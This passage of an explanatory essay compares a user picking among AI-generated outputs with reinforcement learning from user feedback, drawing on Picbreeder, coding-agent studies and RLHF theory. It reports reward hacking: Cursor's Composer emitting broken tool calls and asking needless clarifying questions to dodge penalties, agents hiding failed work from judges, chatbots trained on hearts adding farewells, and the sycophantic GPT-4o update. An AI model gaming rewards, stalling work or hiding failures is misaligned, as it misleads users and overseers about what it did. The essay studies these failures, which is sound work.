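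The same research gives no reason to treat choices as people's true preferences. In another experiment, people compared two road-safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other participants were given the same problem with one figure missing and filled in a value that made the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. People give more weight to whatever they consider most important when they choose than when they fill in a figure, perhaps because such a choice is easier to justify. An owner who cares most about quick bookings may therefore pick the quickest page and hardly consider anything else.

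Contradictions of this kind disappeared in some experimental markets where people repeated the task, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent. The owner also repeats the task when she regenerates her page, and she gets immediate feedback, but only on what she can see.

### Breeding pictures

In *interactive evolution*, a person steers a program only by picking favourites. Richard Dawkins introduced the idea in his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker* with a program that draws insect-like figures called biomorphs. *Evolving Line Drawings* explains that a compact genetic code determines what each figure looks like. The user picks the most attractive figure on the screen, and the program makes randomly changed copies of that figure's code. It then draws the new figures, and the user picks again.

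Sims (1991), in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, used this cycle to make plants, textures and animations. Twenty-one numbers, each between 0 and 1, controlled how a plant grew. When the program copied a plant, each number typically had a 20% chance of changing, by at most 0.4, so offspring differed from their parent in about four numbers on average. The user looked at 20 to 40 offspring and picked one or two as parents of the next generation. With two parents, the program usually took each number from one or the other at random. An acceptable plant typically took 5 to 20 generations. Pictures came from formulas that could grow longer as they mutated, and interesting ones often took at least 10 to 40 generations.

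Sims reports that completely unexpected kinds of images emerged, and that users usually gave up trying to understand why a formula produced its picture. They didn't need to understand the formulas to choose, and neither did visitors to an installation described in Ars Electronica (1993), who selected pictures by standing on sensors. These people were non-experts in the same sense as the shop owner, but they could see nearly everything that mattered to them. If a picture looks good, its viewer has what they wanted, even if the formula behind it is ugly.

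Users couldn't see how long a formula was or how long it took to compute, so Sims, who understood the program, wrote a small specification for these qualities instead of leaving them to the user's choices. The program estimated each formula's computing time and discarded slow ones before anyone saw them. Formulas could also gradually grow longer without producing better pictures, so Sims set the mutation rates to make a formula slightly more likely to become simpler than more complex.

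### Picbreeder

People tire of judging pictures. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) cites a 2001 review by Takagi that put a normal session at 10 to 20 generations, which may be too few for a notable result. The paper's website, also called Picbreeder, let users continue from images that other people had published. Each image came from a small neural network that calculated the brightness of every point from its position. Random mutations changed the network and sometimes added parts to it.

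By 2011, users had published more than 7,000 images from over 140,000 generations. That is about 20 generations per image, roughly the limit Takagi reported, but a chain of users could go much further than any one user. One of the best-known images, a skull, took 74 generations. Its ancestors included images that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and people had picked these for their own appeal.

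Picbreeder also avoided combining conflicting tastes, because every user could take an image in a new direction. Joint selection can achieve little. In *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space* (2024), people worked together to evolve images from a generative model, and participants preferred the results to random images in 60% of comparisons. If everyone had the same taste, picking the better of two random images would achieve more, because that image would beat a third random one two times out of three.

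Some of Picbreeder's best images surprised the people who made them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how Kenneth Stanley, one of Picbreeder's creators, was breeding variations of an alien face when the eyes moved down and began to look like the wheels of a car. The experience inspired an algorithm called novelty search, which has no goal and selects whatever differs most from the other results.

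In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011), Woolley and Stanley then tested whether having a goal would have helped. They took six images that Picbreeder users had evolved and ran an automated search for each, using the same software but selecting images by how closely they resembled the target. The search reproduced the simpler images only with much larger networks than necessary, and it never reproduced the more complex ones. The failures included the skull and a butterfly, according to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012). A doughnut doesn't look much like a skull, so a search that rewards resemblance to the skull discards the images that lead to it. It was also futile for people to set out to breed a flower or a butterfly, while novices without a plan often found something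 appealing within 10 to 30 generations.

This is good evidence that a goal can mislead a search when it guides every step. But Woolley and Stanley took their targets from images that Picbreeder had already produced. If its users had started over, they would probably have found other interesting images but no skull, which would be of little use to someone who needed one. A specification also doesn't have to guide every step. The owner could leave the design of her page open and still require that the finished page never give two customers the same slot.

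Picbreeder's users also improved the networks that generated their images, which they couldn't see. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) found that these networks were well organized and captured the main visual regularities of the objects depicted. One possible reason is that well-organized networks have better offspring. If a single part of the network controls both sides of a face, for example, a mutation changes both sides together and the result still looks like a face. Users who pick good-looking offspring would then favour well-organized networks without knowing it, so image quality and network organization would be positively correlated.

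Something similar could happen with code. If each change to the booking page causes new faults, the owner may abandon that version for one that is easier to change. But an exposed phone list doesn't make later versions look worse, so she can't select against it in this indirect way.

Secretan and colleagues concede that Picbreeder and similar systems could not match expert designers. The site had almost 90,000 visits, but most visitors showed little interest in breeding images. Those who bred images could publish whatever they liked, whereas the owner needs one particular thing.

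### Separating choosing from instructing

Because the owner both complains about pages and chooses between them, it is hard to tell how much her choices contribute. Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) separated choices from complaints in 20 experiments with 737 people, reported in *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*. The task was to recreate ten pictures of animals, such as a cat and a penguin, in SVG, which is code that describes shapes for a computer to draw.

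Each attempt went through 15 rounds. The *instructor* looked at the reference picture and the current version, then wrote a request in plain language. GPT-5 changed the code to carry it out. From the third round on, before the instructor wrote, a *selector* compared the latest version with the previous one and kept whichever looked more like the reference. A person or an AI could take either role, and in some experiments nobody selected, so every change stayed. A separate group of 120 people rated how closely the results resembled the references.

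In the main comparison, either people or GPT-5 filled both roles. The two groups started at about the same level, but the people's pictures improved over the rounds while GPT-5's got worse. The table shows the average ratings for the last three rounds.

| Instructor | Selector | Final rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI | None | 1.68 |
| AI | AI | about 1.7 |
| AI | Human | 2.27 |
| Human | None | 2.26 |
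| Human | Human | 2.70 |
| Human | AI | 2.88 |

Hu and colleagues also had GPT-5 rate the pictures, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 2 meant "mostly dissimilar" and 3 meant "slightly similar". If people used the same scale, even the best arrangement didn't produce a good likeness.

When an AI wrote the instructions, human selectors raised the final rating from about 1.7 to 2.27, recovering more than half of the gap to the 2.70 reached when people did both jobs. They seem to have done this mainly by preventing decline. Hu and colleagues report that the pictures improved by 23.4% when people did both jobs, which implies a starting rating of about 2.2. The pictures made with AI instructions and human selectors therefore ended close to where they had probably started. The selectors accepted only 34% of the new versions and otherwise kept the old one. The result for this combination is a rough estimate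 because it comes from only ten attempts.

Human instructions without selection also ended near the starting level, at 2.26. The clear gains came when a person wrote the instructions and someone, human or AI, could reject changes that went wrong.

A selector can communicate much less than an instructor. Thirteen choices between two versions allow 8,192 different sequences, while an instructor can make far more than 8,192 different requests with a single sentence. A selector can reject a version with a badly drawn ear but can't ask for a better ear, and has to wait until the instructor happens to request one.

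People's instructions averaged about 18 words and typically named what to change. GPT-5's averaged 755 words and described the animal in great detail, including its fur and the lighting. Limiting GPT-5 to 10, 20 or 30 words didn't help, so length alone wasn't the problem. Its instructions still contained more description and less guidance about what to change than people's did. Long descriptions of the desired result, which resemble specifications, did worse here than short corrections. That supports looking at a version before deciding what to ask for, though people might have written better descriptions than GPT-5 did.

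Giving AI even a quarter of the rounds was enough to stop the progress. In another set of experiments, Hu and colleagues randomly assigned each round to a person or an AI, who then did both jobs. The final rating was 2.23 when people took three quarters of the rounds and 1.85 when they took one quarter, and ratings didn't improve over time with any of these mixtures. Ten people who worked through whole attempts alone did about as well as groups whose members took turns.

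### Leaving the choice to an AI

Choosing was easier to delegate than instructing. With human instructions, AI selectors did at least as well as human ones, and the difference (2.88 versus 2.70) could be chance. The AI selectors were stricter, accepting 38% of new versions compared with 66% for people. In this experiment, GPT-5 also worked from different evidence than people did, comparing the two versions' code with the reference picture without seeing the versions as images.

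But an AI selector barely helped when an AI also wrote the instructions. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's instructions already follow a fixed preference, so having GPT-5 compare the results adds nothing. GPT-5's ratings showed no overall difference between the pictures made under human and AI direction, and slightly favored the AI-directed ones in the early rounds. Perhaps GPT-5 could more easily detect what went wrong in changes that a person requested.

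The results also depend on the model. When Claude Opus 4.5 filled both roles, the final rating was 2.25, which cut the gap to the human-led attempts from about 1.0 to 0.45. With Gemini 3 Pro it was 1.81. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the human advantage may be smaller now. Letting GPT-5 see the drawn images didn't close the gap, and neither did a more elaborate method in which the selector also suggested improvements. That method may not have been tested fairly, because in both sample verdicts that Hu and colleagues print, the model wrote that neither picture had loaded and picked the first one as a placeholder.

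The task also left out much of what makes the owner's position difficult. Everyone had the reference picture from the start, so nobody had to find out what they wanted, and the experiment couldn't measure the benefit that Slovic's research suggests. Likeness to a picture is also entirely visible, so a human selector could judge everything the raters would judge later. But the task also limited what choosing could achieve, because each selector compared only two versions, one usually an edit of the other. Someone who could pick from several fresh versions would have more to gain.

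Delegating the choice to an AI model seems harder when there is no target. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt version of Picbreeder in which AI models that can interpret images replaced the users. In each run, the models had 2,000 sessions to breed and publish any images they chose. Their collections were less varied and less refined than the human one, and often contained dozens of near-copies of the same form, such as a fox or a fishbone. The models kept starting from the same few images, even when Earle and colleagues replaced some of their choices with random ones.

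Giving the models up to 1,000 personalities made their image collections more varied. By one measure, based on short descriptions of the images, these collections were slightly more varied than the human one. But 10% to 20% of their images were uninterpretable, noisy patterns, which probably inflated the score because a captioning model can describe noise in many ways. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept refining particular images more.

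## How user selection compares with reinforcement learning from user preference

The shop owner's choices don't change the model by themselves, but companies can use people's preferences to change it, usually through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. Training then adjusts the first model to produce outputs that the reward model predicts people will prefer.

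### The same target

Training for reward alone has a drawback that Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call distribution collapse. The ideal result of such training is a model that produces its highest-scoring output over and over. Companies therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original mix of outputs. If *p(x)* is the chance that the original model produces *x*, *q(x)* the chance that the trained model does, *r(x)* the reward and *b* the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximize

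*average reward under q − b × KL divergence of q from p*

The mix that maximizes this is

*q\*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/b) / Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives *r(x)* = *b* log(*q\*(x)*/*p(x)*) + *b* log *Z*. If we put this into the quantity to be maximized, it becomes *b* log *Z* minus *b* times the KL divergence of *q* from *q\**. The first part doesn't depend on *q*, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two mixes are the same. So nothing beats *q\**.

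If the reward *r(x)* is the logarithm of *a(x)*, the chance that the owner accepts page *x*, and *b* is 1, then exp(*r(x)*/*b*) equals *a(x)* and *Z* equals her overall acceptance rate *A*. The formula becomes *p(x)a(x)/A*, which is exactly the distribution of pages she gets by rejecting pages until one satisfies her.

Comparisons between pairs can produce the logarithm. Reward models commonly assume that the odds of preferring one output over another depend on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are logarithms of acceptance rates, someone who accepts one page 60% of the time and another 40% of the time will pick the first in 60% of direct comparisons. The match between user selection and reinforcement learning depends on the choice of reward. If a company used the acceptance rate itself as the reward and set *b* to 0.1, training would favour the first page by a factor of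 7.4 instead of 1.5.

Korbak and colleagues see rejecting and training as two ways to reach the same target, which is the model's original mix of outputs updated with evidence about what people want. Rejection draws samples from the updated mix, while training adjusts the model to imitate it. A company can therefore choose the wrong target, or choose the right one and fail to reach it through training. The owner always reaches her target as long as her standard stays fixed and her tries are independent. Under those conditions, if her choices do nothing about the exposed database, the problem is her standard.

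Real training only approximates the formula. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic correctness check, but that many practical algorithms maximize something slightly different. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the match holds only in the limit, and that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. The formula is still a good guide to the direction in which a reward pushes a model, but it is less reliable for predicting where a particular model ends up.

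### Judging results and judging steps

A model can be trained with *outcome supervision*, which rewards the finished result, or *process supervision*, which rewards each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on grade-school mathematics. One model learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another learned from worked solutions that people had written. They got similar shares of answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But among the solutions with a correct answer, 19.8% of the first model's contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. In one such solution, the model wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and still arrived at the right number of face masks. The step-error percentages are rough because the raters often disagreed about what counted as a wrong step.

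*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared feedback on each step of a solution with feedback on its outcome as ways to train a judge. The model that wrote the solutions stayed the same, so the comparison tested selection. When the judges picked the best of 100 answers to recent exam questions in mathematics and science, the one trained on steps was right 72.9% of the time and the one trained on outcomes 63.8%. On competition-style problems, the step-trained judge's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. The two judges had learned from different sets of solutions, but step-by-step feedback also did better in a smaller experiment where the solutions were the same.

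These are old models, but the gap between results and reasoning also appears in newer ones. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained a small model to choose chess moves and explain them. Rewarding only the move raised the share of best moves from 21% to 53%, but the share of positions in which the model chose the move it had itself rated highest fell from 96% to 72%. When the training also rewarded correct claims in the explanation, the model chose moves just as well and chose its highest-rated move 98% of the time.

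The owner's verdict on a finished page is an outcome signal. Her choice of the nicer of two pages is also an outcome signal, since *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) treats preferences between whole results as an extension of outcome supervision. When she accepts a page, she accepts the calendar, the storage of phone numbers and the rules about who may read them all together, so she cannot reward the calendar and object to the rules.

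An outcome signal can still teach good steps when bad steps spoil the outcome. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to check solutions by rewarding it only for predicting whether the outcome is correct, and the model learns to check the steps as well. Uesato and colleagues similarly found that their outcome-trained judge agreed with human labels of individual steps 85% of the time, more often than with the outcome labels it had learned from (77%). They warn that mathematics is a favourable case, because a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. A web page still works when its database is left open to the public, so the outcome doesn't reveal that mistake.

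Uesato and colleagues generally recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete test of the result exists, and they say a user's quick inspection can be such a test. Inspection comes close to a reliable and complete test for a picture, but not for a booking page that exposes phone numbers.

### From keeping a flaw to producing it

User selection filters a model's outputs, whereas training changes which outputs the model produces. Their strength can be compared in bits, where each bit halves the possibilities. A user who accepts a quarter of the outputs therefore applies two bits of selection. *RL's Razor* (2025) shows that keeping only acceptable outputs is the smallest change to the original distribution, measured by KL divergence, that makes every output acceptable. The size of that change is the negative logarithm of the acceptance rate, which is two bits, or 1.39 nats, in this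 example. If the user's decisions also depend on her mood, the distribution changes by less.

Two bits of selection also limit how much she can favor any kind of page. Even if she accepts every page of that kind, it will be at most four times as common among the pages she keeps as among those the model generates. A flattering flaw found in 1% of the model's pages will be in at most 4% of those she keeps. More bits take more tries, and ten bits would take about a thousand booking pages, which is more than anyone would look at.

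Training can spread that work over many people. For yes-or-no rewards, *RL's Razor* describes a common training method as repeatedly keeping the outputs that earned a reward and fitting the model to them. Suppose a company did this with users like the owner, who all have the same chance of accepting a given page, and the model copied the accepted mix perfectly each time. After *k* rounds, the chance of each page would be proportional to *p(x)a(x)^k*. Training on log *a(x)* with *b* = 1/*k* has the same target. The owner would also get this mix if she kept regenerating until *k* such users, judging independently, all accepted a page.

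The table follows the three defects from the earlier example, assuming that the acceptance rate is the same for all pages with a defect and for all pages without it.

| Defect | Acceptance ratio | Original output | After one user's selection | After 2 rounds of training | After 10 rounds of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead button | 0.1 | 40% | 6% | 0.7% | almost 0% |
| No access control | 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
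| No validation check | 1.5 | 20% | 27% | 36% | 94% |

Training does both more good and more harm than selection. The dead button almost disappears, so the next owner benefits from other people's rejections and needs about two tries instead of three. But nearly every page now lacks a check that one user's choices had made only slightly more likely to be missing. No real company would train for ten rounds on one signal with a perfect copy each time, and the penalty exists partly to prevent such drift.

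Training can also produce combinations of reassuring features that a single user would almost never see. Suppose the model sometimes adds any of ten touches that do nothing, such as a padlock icon or a "verified" label. Each appears in a tenth of its pages, independently of the others, and makes people 1.2 times as likely to accept the page. Only one page in ten billion has all ten, and among the pages a single user would accept, about one in two billion does. After twenty rounds of the same idealized training, 12% of pages have all ten. This can happen without anyone asking for such a page or imagining it, because each round makes every touch a little more common.

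### When the reward comes too early

The owner keeps using her page after she accepts it. In the earlier example, a month of real use let her reject most of the double-booking pages she had missed in a few minutes of clicking, which cut their share from 50% to 17%.

A company that records her verdict when she puts the page online learns nothing from that month. Its reward has an acceptance ratio of 1 for double bookings, so training on it leaves the defect in half of all pages. If the company waited and rewarded only the pages still in use, one round of training would reduce the share of pages with the defect to 17%, and a second would reduce it to about 4%. But the company would have to track the page for a month, and she may have moved it to another service by then.

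Waiting wouldn't help with the exposed phone numbers, because the unwanted calls go to her customers and she may never hear of them.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF teaches when the judges see only part of what happened. In its model, a judge sees some of the events, forms a belief about the rest and prefers whatever seems better on average under that belief. If the same events always look the same to the judge, training with unlimited comparisons favours the behaviour that looks best. Lang and colleagues prove that when the behaviour that looks best isn't actually the best, it must have at least one of two faults.

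*Deceptive inflation* and *overjustification* are both defined by comparison with the behaviour that really is best. In deceptive inflation, the judge overestimates the result by more on average, and the result looks better. In overjustification, the judge underestimates the result by less, but what makes it look good also makes it worse. Neither definition requires any intention on the model's part.

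Their examples concern an AI that installs software and can hide error messages or print far too many messages. Hiding errors works much the same way on the booking page. Suppose an AI agent can add text-message reminders that the owner didn't ask for, and succeeds half the time. Working reminders are worth 10 points to her. A failure with an error message is worth −5, because she has to get the broken code removed. A hidden failure is worth −6, because the broken code stays in the page and runs up charges. When she sees no sign of reminders, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, so she values that page at −1.2 points.

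To illustrate overjustification, suppose the agent can add a nightly backup of the bookings, worth 6 points. A quiet backup doesn't show on the screen, and when the owner sees no sign of a backup, she thinks there is a 30% chance that one exists. The agent could also make the page announce its backups in a pop-up, which annoys customers and subtracts 2 points.

| What the agent does | Real value | How it looks to the owner |
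|---|---|---|
| Tries reminders and shows any failure | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries reminders and hides any failure | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Doesn't try reminders | 0 | −1.2 |
| Makes quiet backups | 6 | 1.8 |
| Makes backups with a pop-up | 4 | 4 |
| Makes no backups | 0 | 1.8 |

Training on her judgments would teach the agent to hide failed reminders and to add the pop-up. More suspicion would stop it hiding failures, since hiding no longer benefits the agent once she thinks a hidden failure is more than 83% likely. More trust would stop the pop-up, but it wouldn't produce any backups. If she thought a quiet backup was 80% likely, she would rate a page without a backup as highly as a page with one, and higher than a page with the pop-up.

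Lang and colleagues tested their own examples in tiny simulations with an artificial judge. The behaviour switched where the theory predicted in every case of hidden errors and in all but four cases of excessive messages. The results confirm the calculation but are weak evidence about people, who don't work out expected values. Lang and colleagues consider their assumptions about the judge optimistic and expect real problems to be at least as bad.

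An owner who only selects would also prefer a hidden failure to a visible one, but her preference wouldn't make the agent hide failures more often.

### When partial views are enough

Feedback from a judge with a partial view can still reveal what the judge wants. When judges see everything and choose according to the standard model, their choices determine the value of every outcome, apart from a constant that doesn't affect decisions. Lang and colleagues extend this result to partial views. Training then requires a correct model of how the judge chooses and what the judge believes after each observation, as well as enough comparisons to estimate the choice probabilities. It also requires that no other goal would lead to exactly the same choices, because more data of the same kind couldn't rule that goal out.

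A rough model of the judge's beliefs may be good enough. If only one goal fits the judge's choices, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred goal. In simulations by Lang and colleagues, taking the judge's beliefs into account led to the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth case, another goal also fitted the judge's choices, and the model kept hiding errors.

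*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies this to generated code. A judge scores several programs and misses a vulnerability in one of them. The scores then contain no information about vulnerabilities, so a goal that rewards vulnerabilities fits the scores as well as the true goal does. Adding one program whose vulnerability the judge notices removes the ambiguity, even though the judge still misses the first vulnerability.

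Suppose the owner gives 5 points to a working page she believes is safe, and 1 point to an otherwise identical page after a friend shows her the phone numbers it exposes. The exposure must account for the 4-point drop. The company can then subtract 4 points from every page she liked that exposes phone numbers, provided it knows she thought those pages were safe and can find the exposures itself. If nobody ever shows her an exposure, the company can't learn from her scores that she cares.

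### A single choice trains nothing

If the owner's choices stay on her own computer, the comparison with RLHF makes them sound more dangerous than they are. She is picking one page for one shop, her choice doesn't train the model, and the two-bit ceiling applies however badly she judges. The harm is limited to the defects her page already had, which can still hurt her customers.

The objection fails once a company records users' choices and trains on them. Lang and colleagues note that by 2024 OpenAI's privacy policy allowed it to train models on user feedback. By then, ChatGPT's users could also rate answers that drew on web pages they had never seen. Even without ratings, a log of which version a user rejected, which one came next and where the user stopped could serve as a reward, though stopping may mean that the user was satisfied or gave up.

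A single entry in such a log has almost no effect on training. If users' mistakes were independent and equally likely in either direction, they would largely cancel out, and a model trained on the log could learn more about good booking pages than any one owner knows. But mistakes that most users share don't cancel out. Nearly everyone who tests a form with a made-up phone number finds the page with looser checks easier to use, so a larger log only makes it easier for the reward model to learn to prefer such pages.

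## What models learned when trained on user acceptance

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains two of its models on how users react to them. The simpler of the two, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simple rule. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

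*0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25*

so the model does best by staying silent unless the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. The reward Cursor actually uses also takes into account the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

A company could instead hide a model's weaker suggestions without changing the model. GitHub's Copilot did this in 2022 with a separate filter that scored each suggestion on 11 features and hid those scoring below 15%. Cursor changed the model itself. This requires user reactions to the current version, because reactions to an older one no longer reflect what the model does. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

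The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), while the number of unwanted ones fell. For example, if programmers had accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept about 253 of 790, and unwanted suggestions would drop from 750 to 537. Acceptance is a good signal for reducing unwanted suggestions, because programmers know at once whether a suggestion interrupted them. It is a weaker signal of whether the code is right, because a suggestion with a subtle bug is rewarded as much as a sound one if programmers are equally likely to accept both.

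### Live users as judges

Cursor's other model, Composer, is a coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle, repeated as often as every five hours, that turns users' responses into rewards, uses them to update the model, tests the new version and releases it. In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Composer also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain part of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups.

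Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards, one of which was to produce a broken tool call on tasks it was likely to fail. This worked because Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid tool call, such as a faulty command to read a file. If success earns 1 point, failure loses 1 point and the model has a 20% chance of success, a valid attempt earns −0.6 points on average, while a broken call earns 0. Tab also earns 0 when it shows no suggestion, but Cursor wanted Tab to use that option. Cursor fixed Composer's behavior by counting broken calls as failures.

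Composer also began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Such questions can help when a request is vague, but this reward always favoured asking, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more opportunities to cheat but makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and complain when it goes wrong, so each attempted cheat works like a bug report. This argument is convincing for a button that does nothing, but already less so for Composer's excessive questions, which the company says its monitoring caught.

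The argument fails for defects that users can't see. If Composer built the shop owner's booking page and left the phone numbers exposed, she would send no dissatisfied follow-up and the code would stay in place, so the page would be a success by both of Cursor's measures. A simulation that tried to fetch the phone numbers as a stranger would catch the flaw every time. Simulations are better at revealing problems that somebody thought to test for, including those users wouldn't notice, while real users are better at revealing visible problems that nobody anticipated. Jackson and colleagues' claim that a higher reward means a better model depends on their condition that the reward "truly captures what users want".

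Most of Cursor's users are programmers, though, and some of them read the code, so a model trained on their reactions could help the shop owner. Suppose a tenth of users reject every page with an exposed database and the rest don't notice the exposure. The acceptance ratio is then 0.9, and ten rounds of the idealized training described earlier would cut the share of exposed pages from 30% to 13%. But if the other users were 11% more likely to accept an exposed page, perhaps because it spares customers a login, the two effects would cancel. The protection would also weaken as more people who can't read code joined.

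### Inferring approval from the next message

Users rarely say outright whether they approve of a result, so the Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, inferred approval from what users did next. Accepting a result and adding a new requirement can count as approval. Rewording the same requirement probably means the agent misunderstood it. The researchers had a language model label 535,737 exchanges between a coding assistant and senior software engineers at their company. The labelling model had to cite the user's words as evidence and choose "neutral" when in doubt. It also recorded whether a complaint was fair, since users sometimes reject work that follows their instructions.

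Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the users' messages were neutral, 20.0% were negative and only 3.5% were positive. Users mostly moved on when the work seemed fine and complained when it didn't. Of the complaints, 56.6% were about faulty execution and 21.1% were about misunderstandings.

Dropping the work that users had rejected made the model worse. Trained to imitate everything in the log, it solved an average of 41.8% of tasks across three software repair benchmarks. Leaving out the rejected parts lowered this to 37.2%, while giving them 80% of the normal weight raised it to 44.4%. Even rejected work evidently contains a lot worth learning, which the idealized training from the previous section ignores.

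The team got better results from a method it calls Span-KTO. For each stretch of work that drew a clear reaction, the method calculates

*log(chance under the model in training / chance under the original model)*

and pushes this number up if the user approved and down if the user objected. The model learns neutral stretches by ordinary imitation. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems that automatic tests check, the share of solved tasks rose from 54.2% with plain imitation to 59.8%. On one of the team's internal benchmarks it rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. When the model failed a task, it also made fewer pointless attempts and explained the problem more clearly.

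These results suggest that training on approval does more than make models pleasing, because the benchmarks test whether the code works, regardless of whether anyone likes it. But the approval came from senior engineers, who can object to things that the shop owner would never notice. The model also learns from work that users don't object to. If an engineer overlooks an exposed database and moves on, the exchange is likely to count as neutral, and the model learns to imitate the flawed work.

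### Hearts for a chatbot

The users of Meta's AI chatbot resemble the shop owner more closely, because most of them presumably have no technical training. They can react to a reply with a heart, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies to predict these hearts. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active the following week. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the change in real hearts.

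The researchers then trained three versions of a model, varying only the weight given to predicted hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies and learned from the one that scored best, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This is best-of-n with *n* = 4, repeated over thousands of training steps. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

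| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.72% | none |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The replies became more cheerful, and the number of hearts rose most in role play, relationship support and casual chat. Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to only about 280 more per million replies.

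The model learned to say farewell because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, even if they don't want it to end. Replies containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely to get a heart as the average reply. With an acceptance ratio of 2, two rounds of the idealized training would raise the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8%, the same share observed in the most heavily trained version. The exact match is probably luck, since the real training was more complicated, but a modest ratio is clearly enough to produce the effect. In one conversation, the most heavily trained version answered gibberish with one farewell after another. Both versions trained on hearts also asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

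False statements are a more serious problem than misplaced "bye"s, which users can see and the researchers could count. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so a false reply could score about as well as a true one if both were cheerful. The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users seldom give a heart to a reply that refuses their request. The separate safety reward was meant to counteract this, but safety scores still fell somewhat.

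### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

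This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The company says only that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. So the incident is good evidence that a model trained partly on approval became sycophantic, but weaker evidence that the ratings alone caused it.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to follow the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. Because user approval had also helped to train the model, it could hardly reveal the problems that training on it had caused.

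What happened next partly supports Cursor's argument about real users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, and their use of the new version made the problem clear within days. But the users in the trial had approved of the same model. A flattering answer can please the person who gets it and look bad only to someone who sees the model's answers to other people.

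### When approval rises and correctness does not

An earlier experiment tested whether such training makes people worse at spotting errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to write programs and to answer questions about long stories, then asked people to judge the results. They recruited ten students with Python experience to judge the programs. The students had ten minutes per program, could run it on their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts.

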